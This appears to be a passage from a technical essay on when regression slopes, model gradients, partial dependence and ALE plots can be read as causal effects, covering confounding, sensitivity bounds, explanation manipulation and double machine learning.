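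The effect term is older than that. Altonji and Matzkin (2005), in *Cross Section and Panel Data Estimators for Nonseparable Models with Endogenous Regressors*, proposed a way to estimate what they call a local average response. Hoderlein and Mammen (2007), in *Identification of Marginal Effects in Nonseparable Models Without Monotonicity*, studied the average structural derivative among units that share both x and the outcome. They showed that quantile regressions can recover it without the usual assumption that Y always rises with the hidden causes. Hoderlein and Mammen (2009), in *Identification and estimation of local average derivatives in non-separable models*, extended the idea to variables related to the hidden causes.

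In *Identification and Identification Failure for Treatment Effects Using Structural Systems*, White and Chalak (2013) introduced an "exogeneity score" that let them write the bias in an effect as an omitted-variable term. Detommaso and colleagues add a version for structural causal models, a proof that connects it to the graphical rules for adjustment, and a way to compute it automatically.

Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Structural Representations and Identification of Marginal Policy Effects*, prove a similar split for quantiles, such as the median wage. A common type of quantile regression estimates the average structural derivative among people at a given quantile, minus a term that contains the score of the hidden causes. In the Gaussian example, the two parts are again +1 and −1.5 at every quantile.

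The covariance form can also be used to bound the bias without measuring U. Zhang (2025), in *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect*, averages the causal derivative over the whole population and assumes a cap on how much U can shift the odds of one dose against another. Under this assumption, the score of X given U differs from the score computed without U by at most γ, so the bias is at most γ times the average distance of Y from its median among cases with the same x and o. The analyst has to choose γ, and the assumption can fail for every choice. It does in the Gaussian example, because the two scores differ by u − x/2 and U can be arbitrarily large.

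### Conditional-mean plots and accumulated local effects

Nothing in the derivation requires Y to be a real-world outcome. If we replace Y with a model's output f(X), and the hidden causes with the model's other features, the same steps apply to a plot that some analysts use to explain models. A conditional-mean plot shows E[f(X) | X_j = x], the average output among cases whose feature j equals x, for each value of x. Write X_R for the remaining features. The slope of the plot is

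E[∂f/∂x_j | X_j = x] + Cov(f(x, X_R), ∂log p(X_R | x)/∂x | X_j = x).

The first term is the model's gradient for feature j, averaged over the cases where that feature equals x. The second arises because the distribution of the other features changes with x. Those features are all in the data, unlike the hidden causes of an outcome, so an analyst can separate the two terms without a causal graph of the world.

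Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, compares the second term to omitted-variable bias and proposes a plot without it. An accumulated local effects (ALE) plot averages the gradient among the cases at each value and then adds up these averages from the lowest value z₀ to x:

ALE_j(x) = ∫ from z₀ to x of E[∂f/∂x_j | X_j = z] dz − constant.

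The constant centres the curve on zero. To estimate the curve, Apley divides the feature's range into intervals with equal numbers of cases. He runs the model twice for each case, with the feature set to the upper and then the lower edge of its interval and the other features left at their recorded values. The average difference within an interval is the step for that interval, and the steps add up to the curve. The method works for models without gradients, such as decision trees, and needs two runs per case regardless of the number of intervals. It also keeps the inputs close to real cases, which partial dependence plots do not.

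Apley's first test uses 200 points with two nearly equal features and the outcome x₁ + x₂². The true effects are a straight line for x₁ and a parabola for x₂. Because the features nearly match, both conditional-mean curves should be close to x + x², and the two that Apley computed from a fitted decision tree nearly coincided. The ALE curves were close to the line and the parabola. For x₁, ALE subtracts one model output from another for the same case, so the x₂² in both cancels. More generally, if f is a sum of separate functions of each feature, the ALE curve for each feature equals that feature's function, up to a constant.

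The curves are harder to read when features interact. Apley considers f = x₁x₂, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The average of x₂ among cases with x₁ = x is ρx, so the conditional-mean curve is ρx² and its slope is 2ρx. Half of that slope, ρx, is the average gradient, and the other half is bias. The ALE curve is therefore ρ(x² − 1)/2. (Apley gives it as ρ(x² − 1), which is the centred conditional-mean curve with the bias still in it.)

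With a positive correlation, this ALE curve is U-shaped, although the output for any single case is a straight line in x₁ with slope x₂. The curve bends because each step averages over different cases. On the left, most cases have a negative x₂, so raising x₁ lowers their output, while on the right most have a positive x₂, so raising x₁ increases it. Each step correctly gives the average effect on the output for the cases near it, but the rise from one end of the curve to the other is not the effect of moving any particular group of cases that far. Apley advises against interpreting a single-feature curve in isolation when interactions are strong.

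ALE plots also describe only the model they are given. In the Gaussian example, a model that receives both X and U and fits perfectly is f(x, u) = x − 3u. Its conditional-mean plot for X has a slope of −0.5, while its ALE plot has a slope of +1, the true effect of X on Y. A model that receives only X instead learns f(x) = −0.5x. Because it has no other features that could shift with x, its two plots are identical, with a slope of −0.5. The ALE plot still correctly shows how the output responds to X, but the confounding is now part of f, and no plot of f can remove it.

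## The assumptions that make an observational derivative causal

The bias in a slope disappears if, among cases with the same covariates, the mix of hidden causes does not shift with x. Nobody can observe that mix, so an analyst who wants to interpret a slope as an effect has to argue for assumptions that imply it does not shift, and five are enough. Let W be the covariates the analyst holds fixed, and let Y_x again be the outcome a case would have if someone set X to x.

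- The intervention is well defined. A case with X = x has the outcome Y_x however it came to have that value, and its outcome does not depend on the X of other cases.
- There is no unmeasured confounding. Among cases with the same W, the value of X is independent of what Y would be under each setting of X.
- X does not affect anything in W.
- There is support near x. Cases with W = w occur at every value of X in some small interval around x.
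- The average of Y_x is smooth in x, so that it has a slope.

Hines, Diaz-Ordaz and Vansteelandt (2023), in *Optimally weighted average derivative effects*, give a similar list. The proof takes three lines and follows one by Zhang:

E[Y | X = x, W = w] = E[Y_x | X = x, W = w]

= E[Y_x | W = w], and therefore

∂/∂x E[Y | X = x, W = w] = ∂/∂x E[Y_x | W = w].

The left side of the last line is the observational derivative, and the right side is the rate at which the average outcome of cases with W = w would change if someone changed X for all of them.

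### Where the proof uses each assumption

The first line replaces a case's observed outcome with the outcome it would have had if someone had set X to its observed value. This requires a well-defined intervention. Body weight may not have one, because losing ten kilograms through exercise has different consequences from losing them through illness, so there is no single Y_x for the lower weight. Some features do not allow an intervention at all. *Causal Dependence Plots* (Loftus, Bynum and Hansen, 2023) gives the example of a model whose inputs include a country's population, GDP and GDP per capita. Nobody can change one of these without changing at least one of the others, though a gradient for each is easy to compute.

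The second line drops the condition X = x. With no unmeasured confounding, the cases with W = w observed at x are representative, with respect to Y_x, of all cases with W = w. The same step also relies on the assumption that X does not affect W. This assumption is listed separately because it can fail even in a randomised experiment, where confounding arises only if the analyst holds fixed something that the treatment has changed.

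The third line takes the derivative of both sides. The derivative at x depends on values close to x, so the first two lines must hold throughout a small interval around x, and there must be cases throughout that interval. Smoothness guarantees that the derivative exists. For example, if families below some income receive a scholarship, college enrolment may jump at the cut-off, in which case it has no slope with respect to income there. For a yes-or-no outcome, no single case changes smoothly, so Zhang requires only that the average does.

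The proof covers only the true conditional expectation. The gradient of a fitted model may differ from the slope of that expectation if the model is misspecified.

### Why a derivative needs only local support

Suppose a doctor gives patients with severe symptoms 40 to 60 milligrams of a drug and patients with mild symptoms 10 to 30. The records can show what one more milligram does in either group. They include no severe patients on 20 milligrams, so they cannot show what would happen if every patient took that dose.

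Rothenhäusler and Yu (2019), in *Incremental Causal Effects*, build on this difference. Their incremental effect is the limit, as h shrinks to zero, of

(E[Y_{X+h}] − E[Y_X]) / h.

Some interventions add the same small amount to everyone's current value of X, as when a government raises a tax slightly or a taxi platform raises pay slightly. Under the assumptions above, the average effect on Y per unit added equals the observational derivative ∂/∂x E[Y | x, w] averaged over the observed cases. Estimating E[Y_x] for the whole population, by contrast, requires cases at x for every value of W.

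Rothenhäusler and Yu also show that the assumption about confounding need only hold locally. Near each observed value of X, a hidden cause must be unrelated either to small differences in X or to the outcome, but it may be related to both over larger differences in X. In their example, a hidden trait H has a standard normal distribution. People with a positive H receive positive treatment values and everyone else receives negative ones, with magnitudes drawn from the same distribution in both groups. The outcome under treatment t is 2t, plus (t − 1)H if t is above 1.

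Consider the people at t = 3. All of them have a positive H, with an average of about 0.8, so their average outcome is 6 + 2 × 0.8 = 7.6 and the slope there is 2.8. Giving these same people slightly more treatment really would raise their outcomes at a rate of 2.8. But if everyone received t = 3, the average outcome would be only 6, because H averages zero in the whole population. The slope is right about a small change for the people at 3, and the level is wrong about a policy of giving everyone 3. (Rothenhäusler and Yu state their condition as an equality between the density of the treatment given H and its density overall. In the example these differ by a factor of two, but a constant factor has no effect on the slope of a log density, which is all that enters the bias.)

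### When X affects a covariate

Let X₁ be random, and let

X₂ := 3X₁ + noise, Y := X₁ + 2X₂.

Raising X₁ by one unit raises Y by 1 directly and by 2 × 3 = 6 through X₂, so its total effect is 7. The best predictor of Y from both features is x₁ + 2x₂, in which the slope on X₁ is 1.

The second line of the proof fails even though X₁ is random. As with the earlier mediator, among cases with the same X₂, those with a higher X₁ have a lower noise term in X₂, so their outcomes would differ from the others' even if X₁ were set to the same value for all of them. The slope of 1 is the direct effect of X₁ and omits its effect through X₂.

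With a suppressor, the slope is not an effect on the outcome of any kind. Suppose a model has to predict people's body weight, Y, from two measurements. X₁ is the reading of a scale on which they stand fully dressed, and X₂ is the weight of their clothes, D. Then

X₁ = Y + D, X₂ = D,

and the best predictor is x₁ − x₂, which is exactly right for everyone. It gives the clothes a slope of −1. Putting on a heavier coat does not make anyone's body lighter, and if clothing is unrelated to body weight, X₂ alone does not even help to predict Y. The slope arises because the model compares people with the same reading, and among them, those with heavier clothes must have lighter bodies. The clothes affect the reading, so the reading does not belong in the adjustment set for the clothes. The slope of +1 on the reading is not an effect on body weight either, since tampering with the scale changes nobody's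 weight.

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, point out that an optimal model must use any available suppressor to remove irrelevant variation from a feature that does carry information. A translucent watermark over the object in a photograph could be a suppressor. To test whether such roles explain attribution scores, they trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs. One group trained on images in which the watermark was more common on dogs, another on images in which half of each class had it, and a third on images without watermarks.

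Five attribution methods gave the watermarked area much more importance whenever a test image had a watermark, even in networks trained on images without watermarks. The watermark's presence accounted for more than 45% of the variation in the scores, while its relation to the class in training accounted for at most 3%. Suppression is therefore not the main explanation for the high scores. Clark and colleagues attribute them to the watermark's visual prominence. If they are right, the scores don't reliably show even what the networks had learned.

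### The Table 2 fallacy

Medical papers often describe the participants in Table 1 and list adjusted associations with the outcome in Table 2, all from one regression. Westreich and Greenland (2013), in *The Table 2 Fallacy*, warn against reading all the rows as effects of the same type. In their example, a regression predicts stroke from HIV infection, smoking and age. They assume that age influences smoking, that both influence the risk of HIV infection, and that all three influence the risk of stroke.

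Smoking and age are a valid adjustment set for HIV, so the coefficient for HIV represents its total effect. The coefficient for smoking leaves out any effect through HIV, and the coefficient for age leaves out any effect through smoking or HIV. These two coefficients therefore represent partial effects, which are not directly comparable with the total effect of HIV.

Now suppose that an unrecorded factor influences smoking and strokes, but not HIV directly. The coefficient for HIV is still correct, because holding smoking and age fixed blocks the path from that factor to HIV. The coefficient for smoking is now confounded. The coefficient for age is biased too, because smoking is a collider between age and the unrecorded factor, and holding it fixed makes them related even though they are otherwise independent. The regression still has to include smoking to get the coefficient for HIV right.

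A chart of a predictive model's gradients has the same structure as such a table. Each feature's gradient holds all the other features fixed, regardless of that feature's place in the causal graph. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* makes this point about regression, where the analyst cannot choose a different adjustment set for each variable within one model. The mediator example shows how this affects a ranking of features.

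| Feature | Slope in the model with both features | Total effect on Y | Valid adjustment set |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 1 | 7 | none needed |
| X₂ | 2 | 2 | X₁ |

The model's gradient is larger for X₂ than for X₁, although X₁ has more than three times the total effect. Removing a feature does not solve the problem, because estimating both total effects takes two models. A model with X₁ alone has the correct slope of 7, but a model with X₂ alone has a slope of 2.3 if X₁ and the noise both have a variance of 1, because it no longer adjusts for confounding by X₁.

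The same holds for any model, however accurate, in which one feature affects the outcome partly through another. Westreich and Greenland therefore recommend separate models, each designed to estimate the total effect of one variable, and *Reflection on modern methods* applies the same rule to machine learning. For a model with hundreds of features, this would mean justifying hundreds of adjustment sets.

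### Partial dependence plots as back-door adjustment

As a formula, the height of a partial dependence plot for feature j at x is

PD_j(x) = Σ_r f(x, r) · p(r),

where r runs over the combinations of values of the other features. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, noticed that this is the back-door formula in another notation. If f(x, r) equals E[Y | X_j = x, X_R = r], the two are identical. The plot then shows E[Y | do(X_j = x)], an effect on the outcome and not just on the output, provided that the other features form a valid adjustment set.

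The plot also requires more support than a derivative because it puts the same x into every row. In the doctor example, it would include the model's output for severe patients on 20 milligrams, which is a guess.

Zhao and Hastie's main example is a data set on house prices in 506 areas of Boston. They assume that air pollution does not affect any of the other recorded features, such as crime and the age of the houses, and that those features block the back-door paths. Under these assumptions, the partial dependence plots of three models suggest that pollution makes little difference to prices until nitric oxides reach about 0.67 parts per 10 million, where prices drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether the drop is an effect of pollution or the result of confounding that the features do not capture.

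Distance from the city's employment centres, by contrast, probably affects many of the other features. In the raw data, prices rise with distance. Zhao and Hastie take this as the total effect because they think the other features are unlikely to influence an area's location. In plots from a random forest, which hold features such as crime fixed, prices fall with distance, mostly within the areas closest to the centres. Both can be true if people would pay to live nearer to work but dislike other things about a central location. Reading the plots as the total effect would therefore give the wrong sign.

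Adjustment can also shrink an association without reversing it. Among 39,797 online news articles, average shares differed by up to 30% with the emotional tone of the title, but by at most 10% in the partial dependence plot. The adjustment set is easier to defend here because editors usually settle the title late, after most of the article's other features exist.

### Causal dependence plots

When the plotted feature affects other features, Loftus and colleagues let those features respond. Their method needs a structural causal model of how the features influence one another, in addition to the predictive model. For each case, the analyst uses the causal model to work out the noise terms that would produce the recorded values, sets the chosen feature to a new value, recalculates everything downstream, and runs the predictive model on the result. Averaging the predictions over cases gives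 a total dependence plot.

In the mediator example, if X₁ = 1 and X₂ = 3.5, the noise is 0.5 and the model's output is 1 + 2 × 3.5 = 8. Setting X₁ to 2 changes X₂ to 6.5, and the output becomes 2 + 2 × 6.5 = 15. This rise of 7 is the total effect. A partial dependence plot would leave X₂ at 3.5 and show a rise of 1. Loftus and colleagues prove that partial dependence plots always correspond to this direct effect on the output, with the other features left at their observed values.

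Their own example concerns parental income P, school funding F and graduates' starting salaries S:

F := 2P³ + noise, S := F − P² + noise.

With funding held fixed, the slope of salary on income P is −2P, so higher income lowers salaries. When funding responds to income, the slope is 6P² − 2P. At P = 1, the two slopes are −2 and +4. A random forest trained on data from this system got the direct effect wrong. Its partial dependence curve rose with income instead of falling. An accurate causal model of the features does not correct this kind of error in the predictive model.

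The method also gives the right answer for the suppressor. One more kilogram of clothes adds one kilogram to the scale reading, so the output x₁ − x₂ stays the same and the clothes get a score of zero. The scale reading still gets a slope of +1, because changing it changes the output. The causal model covers the features but not the outcome, so a total dependence plot shows how the predictive model's output would respond to a change in a real feature. Reading it as an effect on the outcome also requires assuming that the predictive model is right and that nothing unmeasured confounds the features with the outcome.

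### How far an unmeasured confounder can move the average derivative

An analyst who cannot rule out confounding can still ask how much of it would change the conclusion. Rothenhäusler and Yu prove that, when the analyst has recorded W but not U, the average derivative is wrong by at most

E[ |E[Y | X, W] − E[Y | X, W, U]| · |∂log p(X | W)/∂x − ∂log p(X | W, U)/∂x| ].

The first factor is how much knowing U would change the prediction of Y, and the second is how much it would change the score of X. Since the bound multiplies them case by case, a hidden cause adds little bias if one factor is close to zero wherever the other is large. In the earlier Gaussian example, where the slope was −0.5 and the effect +1, the product is 3(u − x/2)² and its average is 1.5, which equals the size of the bias. If only a tenth of the population followed that example, W included an indicator for that group,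 and the rest had no confounding, the average derivative would be off by 0.15.

Computing this bound requires U, which is precisely what is missing. Zhang's sensitivity analysis replaces the factor for X with an assumed cap, γ, and allows any relation at all between U and the outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome, the bias is then at most

γ · E[min(p, 1 − p)],

where p is the probability that Y = 1 given X and W. Under the cap, U can shift the odds of one value of X against another by a factor of at most e^γ for each unit of distance between them.

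Zhang applies this to 5,219 young Americans to estimate how parental income affected their chance of enrolling in college by age 21, adjusting for race, gender, and parents' education and wealth. The average derivative is 0.108 per unit of log income (95% confidence interval 0.075 to 0.141), so a 10% higher income would raise the chance of enrolment by about one percentage point if there were no unmeasured confounding. The lower bound on the effect reaches zero at γ = 0.323. When one income is double another, this value of γ allows a factor of 2^0.323, or about 1.25. In the worst case, a hidden trait that made families 1.25 times as likely to have the higher income rather than the lower one could account for the whole estimate. Once sampling error is included, a factor of about 1.17 is enough. Zhang mentions ability and place of residence as possible confounders, and neither would need to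 be exceptionally influential to reach these factors.

Values of γ from different studies are not directly comparable. In data on 5,001 Canadian households, two estimators give price elasticities of petrol of −0.28 and −0.16, and their upper bounds reach zero at γ = 0.924 and 0.528, respectively. These values of γ are higher than the one for income, but petrol prices vary much less than incomes. For two prices 10% apart, γ = 0.924 allows a factor of only 1.09.

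A confidence interval that ignores a confounder can miss the true effect almost every time. In the hardest of Zhang's simulations, 95% intervals that assumed no unmeasured confounding contained the true effect in only 2% of 500 runs. Intervals that allowed for some confounding contained it in 73% of runs with γ at about 0.17, and in practically all with γ at about 0.35. The assumption that γ limits the confounding holds only for some larger γ, so the bounds were wider than these data required.

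Dhawan, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bayesian Sensitivity of Causal Inference Estimators under Evidence-Based Priors* that worst-case analyses can be too cautious because they can rest on scenarios that hardly ever occur, such as a population with higher family incomes but less education. They propose averaging over plausible violations of the assumptions instead, with probabilities based on real data. This works best for assumptions about things that researchers can observe somewhere, such as the make-up of a population. Dhawan and colleagues note that the term for unmeasured confounding is inherently unobservable, so its probabilities have to come from judgement or other studies.

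### Dividing up the confounding by recorded covariates

A sensitivity analysis treats the recorded covariates as given. Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues (2026), in *ConfoundingSHAP*, ask which of them account for the difference between a raw comparison and an adjusted one. Their method is for treatments with two values. For a set S of covariates, they define the remaining bias as

b_S = (difference between treated and untreated cases with the same values of S) − (average effect in those cases after adjustment for all recorded covariates).

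They then use Shapley values to divide the average bias among the covariates, according to how much adding each one to S reduces the bias. The shares sum to the bias of the raw comparison. In the hospital where doctors gave the treatment mainly to high-risk patients, the raw difference was 0.5 and the adjusted difference was 0.2, so risk level, the only covariate, would get the whole 0.3.

The bias can be positive or negative, so the biases from different confounders can cancel. Suppose one covariate adds 0.3 to the raw difference, another subtracts 0.3, and the two do not interact. The raw comparison is then correct, but adjusting for only one of them would make it wrong. ConfoundingSHAP would give them shares of +0.3 and −0.3, which is more informative than the total of zero. A single covariate's share can also be zero because it increases the bias in some sets of covariates and reduces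 it in others.

In simulations with 17 covariates, the five true confounders consistently received the five largest shares, and covariates that influenced only the treatment or only the outcome received almost nothing. In data from a randomised HIV trial, all the shares were close to zero, as expected under random assignment. In an observational study of a heart procedure in intensive care, a score for the severity of illness was among the leading confounders, which makes clinical sense, and the patients' identification numbers received a share near zero.

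These calculations assume that the fully adjusted estimate is the true effect. When S contains every recorded covariate, the calculated remaining bias is therefore zero by definition, no matter how much bias an unrecorded covariate contributes. The method also relies on the analyst to supply only covariates that precede the treatment. In the hospital where the treatment raised blood pressure, the same calculation would attribute 0.3 of confounding to blood pressure, although that 0.3 is part of the treatment's effect.

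## Why a fitted model's gradient can miss the true regression slope

Even without confounding, an analyst has a model fitted to a finite number of cases, not the true conditional expectation. The model's gradient equals the true slope under correct specification, the assumption that the fitted model is the true conditional expectation. A weaker version requires only that the model class contain the true function and that the fit converge to it as data accumulate. But training and testing compare a model's predictions with outcomes, and two functions can have very similar values without having similar slopes.

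### Small errors in prediction, large errors in slope

Let f be the true regression, and suppose that training produces

f̂(x) = f(x) + sin(n²x)/n.

Suppose the true regression function is f and the fitted model is f̂(x) = f(x) + sin(n²x)/n. A sine lies between −1 and 1, so no prediction is off by more than 1/n. The slope of f̂ is f′(x) + n·cos(n²x), which can be off by as much as n. With n = 10, every prediction is within 0.1 of the truth, but if the true slope is 1 everywhere, the model's gradient is 11 at some points and −9 at others only about 0.03 away. As n grows, the predictions converge to the truth everywhere, while the largest error in the slope grows without limit.

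Test accuracy measures only the error in a model's values, and a small error can have a large slope only if it bends sharply. For an error that repeats or dies away at both ends, the typical size of its slope is at most the geometric mean of its own size and the size of its curvature (its second derivative). The sine error has size 1/n and curvature n³, so this limit is n. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks*, find that gradient errors track this geometric mean in models fitted to 120 physics equations, where the true derivatives are known. Compared with ordinary training, their fitting method reduced the median error by a factor of 2,100 for values, 1,400 for slopes and 780 for second derivatives. The geometric mean of 2,100 and 780 is about 1,280, close to the improvement in slopes.

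Some accurate models have no useful gradient. A decision tree predicts a constant within each region, so its slope is zero except at the jumps. Klyne and Shah (2023), in *Average partial effect estimation using double machine learning*, point out that this rules out using the gradients of random forests and boosted trees, which are among the best predictors for tabular data. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, so its slope is constant on each piece and jumps between them. Fan, Wang and Zhao (2024), in *Conditional nonparametric variable screening by neural factor regression*, show that when such a network grows with the sample, its gradient, unlike its predictions, needs smoothing to converge at the desired rate. Older methods such as splines are safer because the accuracy of their slopes closely follows the accuracy of their fit.

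### Features that always move together

Suppose that X₁ = X₂ in every case and that the average outcome is 2X₁. The model

c·X₁ + (2 − c)·X₂

then makes the same, correct prediction for every value of c. Its gradient is (c, 2 − c), which could be (2, 0), (0, 2) or (100, −98). More data of the same kind cannot narrow this down. The true regression has no slope in X₁ with X₂ held fixed, because no two cases differ in one and agree on the other. The data determine only the sum of the two slopes.

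The attribution scores therefore depend on the fitting procedure. Penalizing the squares of the coefficients gives c = 1. A penalty on their absolute values is the same for every c between 0 and 2, and a common algorithm that starts at zero and updates one coefficient at a time gives all the weight to whichever column comes first. Gradient descent without a penalty changes both coefficients by equal amounts at every step, so any difference between their random starting values remains.

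Many data sets fill only a thin part of the space of possible inputs, so models with very different weights can make the same decisions on the data. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a hypothetical bank whose model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1. The bank adds a third feature, taxes, which always equal 0.4 × income. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, adding 1,000 times that quantity to the model changes no decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and an explanation based on them suggests that the decisions depend on finances.

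Anders and colleagues prove that if data with D features vary along only d dimensions, then for any model there is another with identical outputs on the data and a gradient close to any chosen target. After rescaling, the mean squared difference from the target is at most d/D. In experiments, they trained image classifiers whose explanations all resembled the number 42, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent.

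They also propose a partial remedy: keep only the part of a gradient that points along the data. In the example with X₁ = X₂, this gives (1, 1) whatever c is, and it makes the bank's two models look the same. However, estimating these directions for images takes a lot of computation, and took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for one data set. The projected gradient also does not show which feature matters, since it would still be (1, 1) if only X₁ affected the outcome.

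### Gradients of scores before the softmax

A classifier's gradient can be arbitrary even where there are plenty of data. Most classifiers compute a raw score, or logit, for each class and turn the logits f_i(x) into probabilities with the softmax function,

p_i(x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x)).

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, observe that adding the same function g(x) to every logit changes each logit's gradient by the gradient of g but leaves every softmax probability unchanged at every input, because the factor exp(g(x)) cancels from the numerator and denominator. For example, if two classes have logits 3x₁ and 0, adding 100x₂ to both makes x₂ look far more important than x₁ in the logit gradients, although the probabilities still don't depend on x₂.

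Many saliency maps (pictures that mark the pixels with high attribution scores) use logit gradients. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) describes an image classifier altered so that its logits, but not its final probabilities, depend strongly on one corner of its last pooling layer. Using the gradient of a probability instead removes this problem, because the softmax cancels g, the term added to every logit. It does not remove the problem Anders and colleagues describe, in which the outputs themselves differ away from the data.

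Srinivas and Fleuret also ask why the gradients of ordinary networks look meaningful when training does not require it. They suggest that logits implicitly model how likely an image is within its class. When they trained networks to model this likelihood better, the gradients became more structured and explanatory, but accuracy on a 100-class image dataset fell from 78.01% to 72.20%. So a clear saliency map may reflect what typical images look like as well as how the network tells the classes apart.

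### Predictions for cases that do not occur

Methods that don't use gradients can have the same problem. Permutation importance shuffles one feature's values across cases and measures how much worse the model predicts. If the data include sex and pregnancy, shuffling either one can produce pregnant men, and the importance score then depends on predictions for kinds of cases that were absent from the training data. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) measured the consequences in simulated data with ten features and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 each had a weight of 1.

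When all the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear models ranked them correctly. When features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and neural networks ranked those two above features 3 to 5, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The linear models still ranked the features correctly. They extrapolate just as far, but the true relationship in this simulation is also linear, so their predictions remain correct where there are no data.

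A smaller simulation shows how the forests go wrong. The outcome depends only on x₁, and x₂ is highly correlated with x₁. Near the data, the forest's predictions change with x₁ alone. In the empty corners, where one feature is high and the other low, each tree's prediction comes from cases at one end of the data or the other, so the forest's predictions depend on x₂ as well. Shuffling x₂ moves many cases into those corners, which makes x₂ look important even though it is irrelevant to the outcome.

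Hooker and Mentch recommend refitting the model without the feature, or shuffling it only among cases with similar values of the other features. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) provide a package, *xplainfi*, with several conditional methods, and distinguish a feature's importance to one fitted model, to a learning algorithm and to the best possible prediction. However, these methods measure how much a feature adds to prediction beyond the other features, not the regression slope. When X₁ = X₂, removing either one alone doesn't make prediction worse, so both score zero even if together they determine the outcome.

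Partial dependence plots use the same unrealistic combinations of features, so they can be deliberately manipulated. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, changed models' predictions mainly for combinations that are unlikely to occur. In data on car insurance claims and criminal reoffending, the plots then hid the models' discrimination, while almost all predictions for real people stayed the same. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) surveys other work on such concealment, including a 2022 proof that it remains possible even when a model's predictions are public, if auditors rely on explanations computed afterwards instead of inspecting the model itself.

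### Regularisation bias

A model's slopes can be wrong even in regions the data cover, without any manipulation or duplicated features. Flexible models need regularisation, which is any technique that keeps a model from fitting noise, such as a penalty on large coefficients. Regularisation makes predictions more stable but adds some bias, which can move an effect from one feature to another.

Let W and V be independent standard normal variables, and let X := W + V and Y := W + noise. The true regression is E[Y | X, W] = W, so its slope in X is zero. With unlimited data, a linear model that minimises the mean squared error plus half the sum of the squared coefficients has coefficients of 0.18 for X and 0.55 for W. The penalty is smaller for two moderate coefficients than for one large one, and X can partly replace W as a predictor because the two are correlated. The error resembles confounding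 by W, even though the model includes W.

Analysts normally weaken the penalty as they gather more data, so this bias shrinks. But it usually shrinks more slowly than the sampling error, which falls in proportion to 1/√N for N cases. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, study the problem in a model where the slope is the same for everyone:

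Y = θX + g(W) + e, and X = m(W) + V.

Here θ is the slope of interest, g and m are unknown functions, and e and V are noise that the covariates cannot predict. Suppose we learn g with a flexible method, subtract the estimate ĝ(W) from Y, and regress the remainder on X. The estimate of θ then has an error proportional to the average of m(W)·(g(W) − ĝ(W)). If the learner underestimates g where X tends to be high, the missing part is attributed to X. In their simulation with a random forest, the estimates were badly biased, although the true g was smooth and depended on only a few variables.

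### Double machine learning

The remedy of Chernozhukov and colleagues uses a second prediction, of the feature itself. Averaging the equation for Y among cases with the same W gives E[Y | W] = θm(W) + g(W), and subtracting this from the equation leaves

Y − E[Y | W] = θ·(X − E[X | W]) + e.

So θ is the slope when the unpredictable part of Y is regressed on the unpredictable part of X. In practice, the method has five steps:

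1. Split the cases at random into several groups, often five.
2. Set one group aside, and use the others to train a model that predicts X from W.
3. On the same cases, train another model that predicts Y from W, without X.
4. In the group set aside, subtract both predictions from the actual values to get a residual for X and a residual for Y.
5. Repeat for each group, pool the residuals, and fit a line of the Y residuals on the X residuals. Its slope is the estimate of θ.

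Both models will be imperfect. Let a(W) be the error in the prediction of X and b(W) the error in the prediction of Y. The X residual is then V − a, and the Y residual is θV + e − b. If the line had the correct slope θ, its own residual would be e − b + θa. Least squares chooses the slope that makes this residual uncorrelated with the X residual, so the bias depends on how far the average of

(e − b + θa)·(V − a)

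is from zero. Most of the products average to zero. V has a mean of zero at every value of W, while a and b depend only on W, so bV and aV vanish, and ea and eV vanish because e is noise. What remains is E[ab] − θE[a²]. Every term in it is a product of two errors. If both predictions are off by about 0.1, the remaining terms are of the order of 0.01.

In a variation on the previous example, let Y := X + W + noise, so that θ = 1, and suppose that regularisation shrinks every learned function of W towards zero by the same percentage.

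| Shrinkage | Bias after subtracting only ĝ(W) | Bias with both residuals |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.100 | 0.038 |
| 10% | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 5% | 0.025 | 0.002 |

Halving the shrinkage halves the bias in the middle column and divides the bias in the last column by about four.

The cancellation relies on a and b being unrelated to the noise in the cases used to compute the residuals, so the method splits the sample. A flexible model partly memorises its training cases, including their noise, which makes its residuals for those cases misleading. *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2025) isolates this problem in simulations of a related setting, with a true effect of zero and 200 instruments (variables that can affect the outcome only through the treatment). When boosted trees were trained and evaluated on the same cases, the estimates averaged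 0.37, and none of the 95% confidence intervals in 1,000 simulations contained zero. With sample splitting, the estimates averaged −0.02, and 96% of the intervals contained zero.

The method still needs reasonably good predictions. A common benchmark is that both errors should shrink faster than N^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 cases, so that their product shrinks faster than the sampling error. Ahrens and colleagues note that no known method achieves this for arbitrary functions of many variables. They also re-examined a study of how pay affects the time to fill jobs on an online platform, with the text of the job advertisements among the covariates. Equally reasonable learning algorithms led to substantively different conclusions.

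The model that best predicts the outcome does not always give the best estimate of a treatment effect. Shi, Blei and Veitch (2019), in *Adapting Neural Networks for the Estimation of Treatment Effects*, trained a network to predict both the treatment and the outcome, which helps it keep the covariate information needed for adjustment. Together with a change to the training objective, this reduced the average error in estimated effects from 0.13 to 0.11 on a standard benchmark. They found that such changes improved the estimates even when they made the predictions worse.

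### Average derivatives

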